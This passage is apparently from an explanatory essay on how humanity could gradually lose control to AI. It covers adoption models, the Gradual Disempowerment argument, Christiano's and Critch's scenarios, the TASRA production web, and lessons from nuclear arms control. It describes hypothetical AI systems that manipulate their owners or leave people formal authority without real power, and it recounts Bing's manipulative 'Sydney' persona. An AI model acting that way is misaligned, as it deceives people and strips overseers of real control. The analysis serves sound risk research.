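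- q is the strength of imitation. The model multiplies it by N/M, the share that has already adopted, so the pull gets stronger as the product spreads.

In the Bass model of how new products spread, p is the rate at which people adopt independently and q measures the influence of earlier adopters. Adoption is fastest after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is about six years with the textbook values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. Out of 1,000 eventual adopters, 30 a year adopt at first and about 111 a year at the peak, and 900 have adopted after about 12 years. Competitive pressure would act mainly through q, because each firm that adopts gives its rivals another reason to follow. Doubling q brings the peak forward to about four years and the 900th adoption to about seven.

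The model fixes the number of eventual adopters in advance and assumes that nobody gives the product up. It also leaves out improvements in the product and the growth and failure of firms, which drove the selection example. Its most serious omission here is the difference between using AI and delegating decisions to it. A hospital that uses AI to type up dictated notes counts the same as one that lets AI choose treatments. Adoption could be almost complete when delegation had barely begun, and values of p and q from ordinary consumer products are weak evidence of how fast organisations will give up decisions.

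### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI adoption will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't rule out large effects. They separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect transformative effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

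Liability limits how far people hand decisions to AI, because it makes the person who skips a check pay for the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI, in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect doctors to hand their decisions to a chatbot, because malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all stand in the way.

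The need to reorganise is another limit, and electrification is the usual precedent. In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Early electrified factories often just replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which brought little advantage, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. The big gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The IMF (2025) draws the same lesson from steam, whose benefits in the 19th century came only after 1830 because workers first had to move into factories.

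The electrification of factories is a better guide to how fast firms will delegate decisions to AI than to where that delegation will end. A firm that adds a chatbot to its existing routines is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout. To get the full benefit, the firm may have to redesign its work so that AI systems pass decisions to each other without waiting for a person, and that redesign could remove human control.

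Most offices can start using AI without new wiring. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that developers can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of users almost at once, though they think this has made adoption only slightly faster. One of their examples suggests that the effect can be larger. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use such a model. The supplier could change the default for everyone in one release, without waiting for users to change their habits.

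Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI. Catalini and colleagues predict almost the reverse. Both groups agree that checking will be the valuable human job, but they disagree about whether competitive firms will pay for enough of it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that in law and scientific research, competition can turn AI's productivity gains into an arms race with little benefit to society. A law firm that receives ten times as many AI-written documents from its opponents may have to let AI read them.

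### What organisations have handed over so far

The figures on use support both camps. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan points out in the conference slides *AI as Normal Technology* that this amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are more than two years old and may be out of date.

Experts have also expected a long delay between AI's capability and its full use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the estimates had been 2060 and 2164. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is hard to take literally, since the wording of such questions alone can shift the answers by a decade or more.

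Sarma and colleagues' own work is a small example of delegation under human oversight. Language models did most of the drafting, while the human researchers gave directions, checked the facts and revised the text.

Delegation has gone furthest at the AI companies. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and their agents do a growing share of the research. METR thought the speed-up at Anthropic probably came mostly from AI's help, which suggests that this work is useful as well as plentiful. The speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the view that organisations always take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

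Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. They now stress that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects on society, and they want institutions to reform. They also take more interest in AI that automates AI research, which the 2025 essay barely mentioned. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. Those tests covered open-ended projects, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so the findings can both be true.

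AI laboratories are unusual adopters because they understand the technology, can test much of the software it writes, and do most of their work without oversight from a malpractice court or medical regulator. A hospital or a tax office will probably adopt AI more slowly, but oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even a gradual impact wouldn't make AI like earlier technologies. The laboratories matter more than the average office for the indirect route, because a mistake in training a new model can affect everyone who uses it. They can also still withdraw some of their systems' freedom, as Anthropic did when it restricted internet access after the incidents of summer 2026.

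## How people could lose the power to reverse course

An organisation that delegates a decision to AI can usually take it back if someone there still knows how to make it and the organisation can survive the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to humanity as a whole. Under that test, people who are numerous and well off could still be permanently disempowered, but only if they have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to restore it.

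Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose the ability to reverse course without any AI system seizing power. They use the term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This is the most developed version of the direct route, since every AI system involved could be doing what its owner asked.

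### Why institutions have needed people

The argument has six claims:

1. Markets, governments and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
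4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A ruler who starves the population loses taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some protection regardless of what the constitution says. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this protection because they have never seen a society without it. That also means there is no direct evidence of what would happen if it disappeared.

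### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to supply it. If AI did most of the work, much less of this money would reach households. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people could move into more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those too.

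Competition, taxes and regulation all push firms to delegate work to AI. Employers must pay social security contributions and obey minimum wage laws for human staff, while few such costs apply to AI. Workers also lose a means of protest, because a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people can grow richer while their choices direct a smaller share of the economy. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that people spend on themselves fell from 70% to 14%, they could buy twice as much as before, and the change could feel like prosperity. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even if entertainment is almost free.

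Wages might give little warning before they collapse. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse from their peak shortly before it takes over the last ones.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. This has given even selfish rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. The closest evidence of what happens when this need weakens comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. They depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Taxes on AI companies' profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

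Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Replacing them with automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. Even if elections continued, politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, until neither they nor the voters had much influence over the laws.

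### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas and habits that compete to spread. Harmful ones have often spread successfully, but they have always needed living human followers, and communities they ruined tended to lose out to others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point. Cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete.

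The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney only faintly resembles a culture that could spread without human help.

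AI could also change the standards by which people judge it. Großmann calls this "performative target shift" and gives the example of people gradually accepting AI acting more independently because they deal with it every day. Their approval would be sincere, which would make it hard to say whether they had lost anything. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for disempowerment because people's values guide how they govern everything else. It presents the political effects of social media algorithms as proof that this is already happening, but researchers still dispute how large those effects were.

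### Why one institution may not rescue another

If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy things again, which would restore some of their influence over the economy. But they would lose influence over the government, because they would depend on it for their living while it no longer depended on them for revenue.

A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what its voters read and believe. Giving voters more direct power over the government would avoid that, but would make the government more vulnerable to whatever manipulated the voters. Companies that profit from automation could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

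These examples show that checks between institutions can fail, but not that they will. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco, although a rich industry opposed it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the public and its officials were still indispensable at the time.

### Earlier accounts

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test which messages win votes, but it can't test in the same way whether its candidate's victory would help create the society voters want. In his scenario, AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so society gets better at hitting measurable targets, and these targets gradually diverge from what people care about. For example, police forces could reduce complaints by suppressing them and create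 a false sense of security.

At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for human reasoning to fix, and people hand the repairs to AI that pursues some other measurable target. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. Some countries might stop, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

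He attributes this to a failure to solve "intent alignment", which means getting AI to try to do what people want. His story therefore includes a technical failure, though a diffuse one. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose their influence even if developers solved intent alignment.

Critch gave a different explanation in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process carries on in much the same way whoever fills the roles in it. Competitive pressure to produce is an example, because a manager who refuses to automate loses customers to a rival. Replacing bad managers with good ones therefore changes little.

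People could lose the power to reverse course even without competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system that had to protect people's welfare, but was set back by their interventions, could do best by leaving them formal authority without real power. It compares this outcome to Tocqueville's "mild" despotism, which looks after its subjects and keeps them in perpetual childhood. The result is theoretical, and such a system would already be a technical failure if its developers had wanted people to keep real authority.

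*TASRA* classes harms with no main culprit as "diffusion of responsibility". In one of its stories, employers use a public algorithm to check whether each applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm, so they watch the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them, which makes the predictions look right. Großmann describes a real model of policing with a similar loop. Patrolling an area more leads to more recorded crime, which then justifies still more patrols, even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

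### The production web, stage by stage

The automated companies in *TASRA* become what Critch and Russell call a production web, a group of businesses that supply each other and need nothing from anyone else. The story shows how people can gradually lose the chance to turn back. The final stage is the only one for which it states what people would lose by stopping, so the earlier entries in the last column are inferences.

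| Stage | What happens | What turning back would take |
|---|---|---|
| Useful tools | Managers let software recommend decisions and direct staff | A company stops using the software |
| Forced automation | Companies that keep human staff can't match their rivals' prices | Companies agree to keep people in charge, or a government makes them, and goods cost more |
| Closed loop | Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade mainly with each other | Governments break up the loop and lose a large source of cheap goods |
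| Lost oversight | Auditors find no records they can understand, and board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them | Governments stop companies that still seem to be doing good |
| Dependence | The web's facilities are everywhere, well protected and necessary for basic needs | Decades of hardship and possibly famine, or a war against the companies |

The last good chance to turn back in the story comes during the fourth stage, soon after the loop closes and before people need the web to stay alive. The characters can hardly tell that they have reached this point. Failed audits are a clear warning by then, but living standards are still high, and a politician who proposed a shutdown would be asking voters to give up a great deal because of missing records.

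The web no longer needs people as workers or customers. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch put the chance at about 50% that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. That figure is a personal judgement. The story shows that such an outcome is conceivable but provides no way to calculate its likelihood.

### What makes a change irreversible

People can lose the skills they would need to take work back from AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and firms to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it, which may be well before it does. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that learners would have fewer successful people to copy. The loss would be hard to see at first. If careers last 40 years and a profession stops training newcomers, about three quarters of its members are still working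 ten years later. But if training takes a decade, a country that waits until the last of them retire will have nobody to teach the next generation and will go at least ten years without trained people.

Dependence is a separate obstacle because people may know how to replace a system and still be unable to survive the interruption. *TASRA* compares this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and must then protect the trees. Dependence can also create a point of no return that nobody notices. Suppose an automated system does 1 unit of harm a year, and switching it off would do 3 units of harm today and 1 unit more for every year of delay. A government that looks four years ahead would switch it off now, accepting 3 units of harm to avoid 4. Two years later, the same government would leave it on, because switching it off would do 5 units of harm while the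 system would still do only 4 over the next four years.

Some people will also want to keep the new order. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of entrepreneurs, workers and suppliers whose livelihoods depend on AI continuing to expand. Such a bloc could form even if AI served most people badly. It would have the money to defend itself, and many of its members would only be protecting their jobs.

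The remaining mechanism is speed, because AI systems can make decisions faster than people can review them. A person who reviews one decision a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, which is about 0.05% of the output of a system that makes a million. Checking a sample can still give a good estimate of the average error rate, but it is much worse at revealing a rare disaster or harm that comes from many systems reacting to each other. People can have AI do the checking, but then they have to trust that AI. After the flash crash of 2010, people could repair the damage because they still ran the exchanges.

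These mechanisms call for different precautions. Training programmes preserve skills but do not limit lobbying, and a rule that slows automated trading does not reduce dependence on AI. Only some combination of the mechanisms would make a loss of control permanent, so a society could suffer badly from one and still recover.

### Would AI that serves people warn them?

One view is that people can end up powerless against their will only if their AI fails them. If AI systems really did what people wanted, users could ask where things were heading and what to do about it. An honest system would tell them, and it could help them negotiate an agreement with others in the same position. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem that "corrigibility", meaning AI that helps people correct it, would solve. The post's position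 in the exchange is that technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows what to do even if those plans succeed.

The objection is strong against the later stages of the production web. Auditors who could question honest software would not stay confused for long, and board members could find out what their companies were doing. Without some technical failure, it is hard to see how harm on that scale would stay hidden.

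Warning people about a collective action problem doesn't remove it. A manager who learns that automation will eventually disempower everyone will still lose customers by being the only one to stop. The heads of AI companies have warned that the race between them is dangerous while continuing to compete. AI could help such rivals draft an agreement and check that everyone kept it, which might turn a prisoner's dilemma into an easier coordination problem. But it would also help a company get around the agreement if the company asked it to.

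People may also not want to hear the warning. Someone who asks an assistant for comfort, or for help with this quarter's sales, gets what they asked for. An assistant that kept steering them towards humanity's long-term interests would be less obedient, and some would call it manipulative. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* has made a similar point in reply to critics, saying that much of the harm from unethical business comes from ruthless optimisation and doesn't require outright lies. The paper proposes AI delegates that would argue for ordinary people's interests and keep up with events. These would help most if everyone had one of similar quality.

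### Do owners and voters keep their power?

AI systems don't own companies or vote. If the law stays as it is, a fully automated company still belongs to its shareholders, who can collect the profits and spend them as they like. Critics therefore find it more plausible that a few owners or officials would become extremely powerful than that everyone would lose power at once.

The same author answers that people can hold legal power without real control. Many shareholders know little about what their companies do, and chief executives don't understand most of what happens below them. Christiano imagines investors who try to use their profits to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. However, today's shareholders still receive their dividends despite knowing so little. Passive ownership works as long as courts and police enforce it, so the owners'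 position depends on what happens to the state.

For voters, the evidence from rentier states is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing workers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. It shows that democracy can survive when the state depends less on its people, but nobody knows whether it could survive if the state didn't need them at all.

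Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks the people who control AI may be the real danger. He calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but extreme. Elites have always needed workers and soldiers. If AI and robots replaced both, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to fund a basic income. The leading AI companies could also pressure a whole country by cutting off its access to critical software, much like a national strike.

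This would be a loss of control for humanity as a group, which could no longer set its own goals, but a few people would hold control and could set theirs. Carvalho's preferred remedy is competition policy, which would spread power among more companies. But if rivalry forces companies to delegate to AI, more competition could speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

They would add that the elite might not keep control either, because its members also compete and have to delegate to keep up. They cite an argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power in times of rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were also people, so the example is better evidence that power can move between groups of people than that people can lose it altogether. The claim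 that even a ruling elite could lose power, leaving no people in control, is the least supported part of the case.

### The missing resistance

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the strongest later criticism. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people's resistance to losing their place in society. Workers have resisted before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win protection against AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

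He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong labour protections, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put countries that hold back at a disadvantage. They quote a study of states under competitive pressure: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

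Jedlička's criticism makes it much less believable that people would gradually lose control without resisting. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and he concedes that the direct impact of the early machine-breakers was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. That answer applies only late in the process, because early on the soldiers and police are still people who may sympathise with the protesters. Resistance therefore has its best chance before governments automate their security forces, though most people may still be gaining from AI then.

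### Early signs

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Labour's share of income has by far the best records of the four.

Labour's share of income has been falling in the United States, where employees' pay and benefits made up about half of gross domestic income in 2026. The 60% given in *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from a broader measure that also estimates what self-employed people earn from their work, so the difference between the two figures doesn't represent a ten-point drop.

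The fall in labour's share fits the argument but is only weak evidence for it. The figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as workers' weaker bargaining power. Total pay can also rise while its share falls. If the economy grew by 4% and labour's share slipped from 50% to 49.5%, total pay would still grow by about 3%. The share also doesn't measure influence. Pensioners earn no wages but vote in large numbers, and a population living comfortably on government payments might have no say at all.

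*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines people's real conversations with chatbots for signs of whether users still see reality accurately, know what matters to them and act on it. It connects this to the larger scenario by arguing that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, and that those left out will have fewer ways to affect the systems they live under. But the paper also notes that someone can think clearly, act on their own values and still live in a world that ignores them, so healthy conversations would not show that people as a group were still in control.

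None of these indicators measures whether people could still reverse course. Switching a system off for a day to see whether the work still gets done would test this more directly. Anthropic's customers had an unplanned version of this test in June 2026, when the company withdrew its two most advanced models. Because they could turn to other suppliers, a hospital or tax office would learn more from a day without any AI.

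## What the spread and control of nuclear weapons shows

No society has yet lost the power to reverse course because of AI, so people judging the risk look for precedents, most often nuclear weapons. Governments raced to build these weapons, tried to control them and feared that others would acquire them. This history bears mainly on the indirect route, because no economy ever depended on bombs the way one might come to depend on automated companies.

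### Racing a rival that had given up

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following spring the German war office had a secret project. Physicists who had fled the Nazis had good reason to fear a German bomb. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the German programme was slightly ahead at one stage. In April 1942, it became the first to show that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans.

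Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by the end of that year, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The Americans didn't know this. They spent about $15 million in the first three years of their atomic programme and $1.8 billion in the last three, mostly on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Nearly all of the money was spent racing a rival that had mostly given up.

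The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944, once it was clear that there would be no German bomb. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said that the size of the American effort had already convinced him that Germany could not match it. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies.

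Few of Rotblat's colleagues asked whether they should continue working on the bomb, according to the CERN Courier. Rotblat later heard that some wanted to see whether the calculations were right, others hoped to end the war with Japan quickly, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. Officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target by May 1943, but a historian of the project told Makhijani that the scientists did not know this.

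Ord still thinks racing was reasonable, given what people knew and how bad a Nazi monopoly would have been. But signs of the American work slightly sped up the German programme, and spies passed much of the American work to the Soviet Union. The Soviets accelerated their own project after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1949. The forum post *reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. It isn't clear that this would have been safer.

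### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, which could reach the United States within about half an hour. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that mass production of the missiles had begun, and American analysts accepted this as fact.

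*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird that the CIA published, describes how widely American estimates of Soviet long-range missile forces differed. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a 1961 estimate that the State Department later published, largely settled the matter. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, afterwards gave an even lower figure.

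| Who made the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, in 1960 | About 200 |
| US Army and Navy, in 1960 | About 50 |
| US Air Force, in September 1961 | About 50 |
| Most other US agencies, in September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Ellsberg, looking back | 4 |

The United States had about forty missiles. The gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design.

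Soviet secrecy and bluffing contributed to the mistake, as did American interests. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, and its estimates were the highest. Opposition politicians used leaked figures against President Eisenhower. Analysts also had difficulty showing that the missiles did not exist, since a photograph of one empty site did not rule out missiles at another. Eisenhower stopped spy plane flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly in the hope of an arms control agreement. In August 1960, the first fully successful spy satellite returned more usable pictures than all 24 earlier spy plane flights over the Soviet Union combined.

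By then, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for nuclear attack. This is the security dilemma, in which, as Abraham and colleagues explain, a country that arms for its own safety makes others feel less safe, especially if they can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The Americans had mistaken a future build-up for a present one, but their fear had some basis. The same 1961 estimate included a forecast that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and would eventually want several hundred.

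American officials had made the opposite mistake about the atomic bomb. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to do much with what it had, and the 1949 test surprised most American planners. Two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. The record shows that governments can misjudge a rival badly in either direction, and that good information about a rival can be very valuable.

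Better information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew each other's capabilities took more risks. When the United States publicly revealed its lead in October 1961, it exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and Ellsberg suspected that the humiliation contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

### Why control failed in 1946

For a few months after the war, the United States officially proposed to give up its bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the most detailed account of this episode written with AI in mind. Consultants including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, wrote the first full plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a determined state, so they proposed that an international authority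 own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself.

The financier Bernard Baruch revised the plan and presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, calling it a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different plan five days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous materials | The authority owns all mines and plants | The authority owns only the most dangerous plants, and private firms can mine and refine | States keep them and promise not to make bombs |
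| American bombs | Handed over in stages, last of all | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| If a state cheats | Plants are spread among countries, so no state is left far behind | Swift punishment that no state can veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto stays |

The order of steps was an obstacle to agreement. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to disclose information about both at the start. The United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information and all its bombs. Gromyko's plan had the reverse fault, since the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

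Inspection raised a further problem that no timetable could solve, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb project would also have learned where to aim a first strike. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which mattered less because if a major power had broken the treaty, the others would have had to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan also relied on "denaturing" uranium and plutonium so that they could fuel a power station but not a bomb. This isn't technically possible, although the plan assumed it was, while admitting that the method was not foolproof.

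The vote in December 1946 was ten in favour, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which amounted to a veto. Better diplomacy would probably not have changed the outcome. Stalin was committed to his own bomb, while many American officials supported international control only as long as they had to give up little for it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 in the world.

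Zaidi and Dafoe draw mixed lessons for AI. A frightening technology can turn proposals that would normally look naive into official policy, but the support may be shallow or cynical. They also warn that this is a single case, so we can learn more from how people reasoned and bargained than from the result. Negotiations over AI would face the same problem of who moves first. A leading AI developer that stopped before its rivals had opened their data centres would be in the position Gromyko wanted for the Americans, while a follower that opened its data centres before the leader stopped would be in the position Baruch wanted for the Soviets.

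### Why so few states have the bomb

The UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and five years later governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts this history and concludes that partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. Events in the few decades after the IAEA's founding give this conclusion some support.

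In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later, there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments did nothing, so his figures were partly a warning rather than a failed prediction.

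Governments agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire any, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

The IAEA checks the promise through safeguards, which work much like a financial audit. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. It is easy to check whether that much is missing from a store of sealed fuel rods, but hard in a large processing plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten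 bombs.

Security guarantees gave some countries less reason to want a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one but relied on American protection. Taiwan began secret work on a bomb in the 1960s and South Korea in the 1970s. Both depended on the United States for their defence, so American pressure got them to stop. But such promises can fail. Ukraine received assurances about its borders when it gave up its nuclear weapons in 1994, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

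The main physical barrier to building a bomb was fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. Separating the useful kind of uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Knowledge was much easier to get. The US government published a semi-technical account of the bomb days after Hiroshima, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian.

That barrier is now lower. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges to work, which Ord estimates are about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods. In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and governments broke it up only after intercepting a shipment to Libya in 2003. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty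 in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Scarcity alone probably didn't keep the number of nuclear-armed countries low, because few new countries built bombs even after enrichment became much cheaper. It's hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, since the countries most willing to sign were those that didn't want nuclear weapons. The treaty, security guarantees and the difficulty of making fissile material probably reinforced one another. A country had to spend years on a conspicuous project, which gave its allies and enemies time to persuade it to stop, threaten it or attack its plants.

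### The danger of merely having them

Some of the most dangerous moments arose without anyone deciding to attack. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell. One went through most of the steps that arm it, and a later government review concluded that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused it.

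The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states might mean more caution, because each would have so much to lose. Scott Sagan replied that armed forces are ordinary organisations, which make mistakes and hide them. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't settle the argument. If the chance of one had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union's first test, the world would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for 77 years.

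All these dangers come from weapons that work, but the closest precedent for the shared hazard in the race models is the fear that a test would ignite the atmosphere, which Arthur Compton had weighed against a Nazi victory. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a bomb might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that could spread around the world. His colleagues calculated that, even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, the hot air would lose more energy as radiation than the reaction released, so the reaction would die out.

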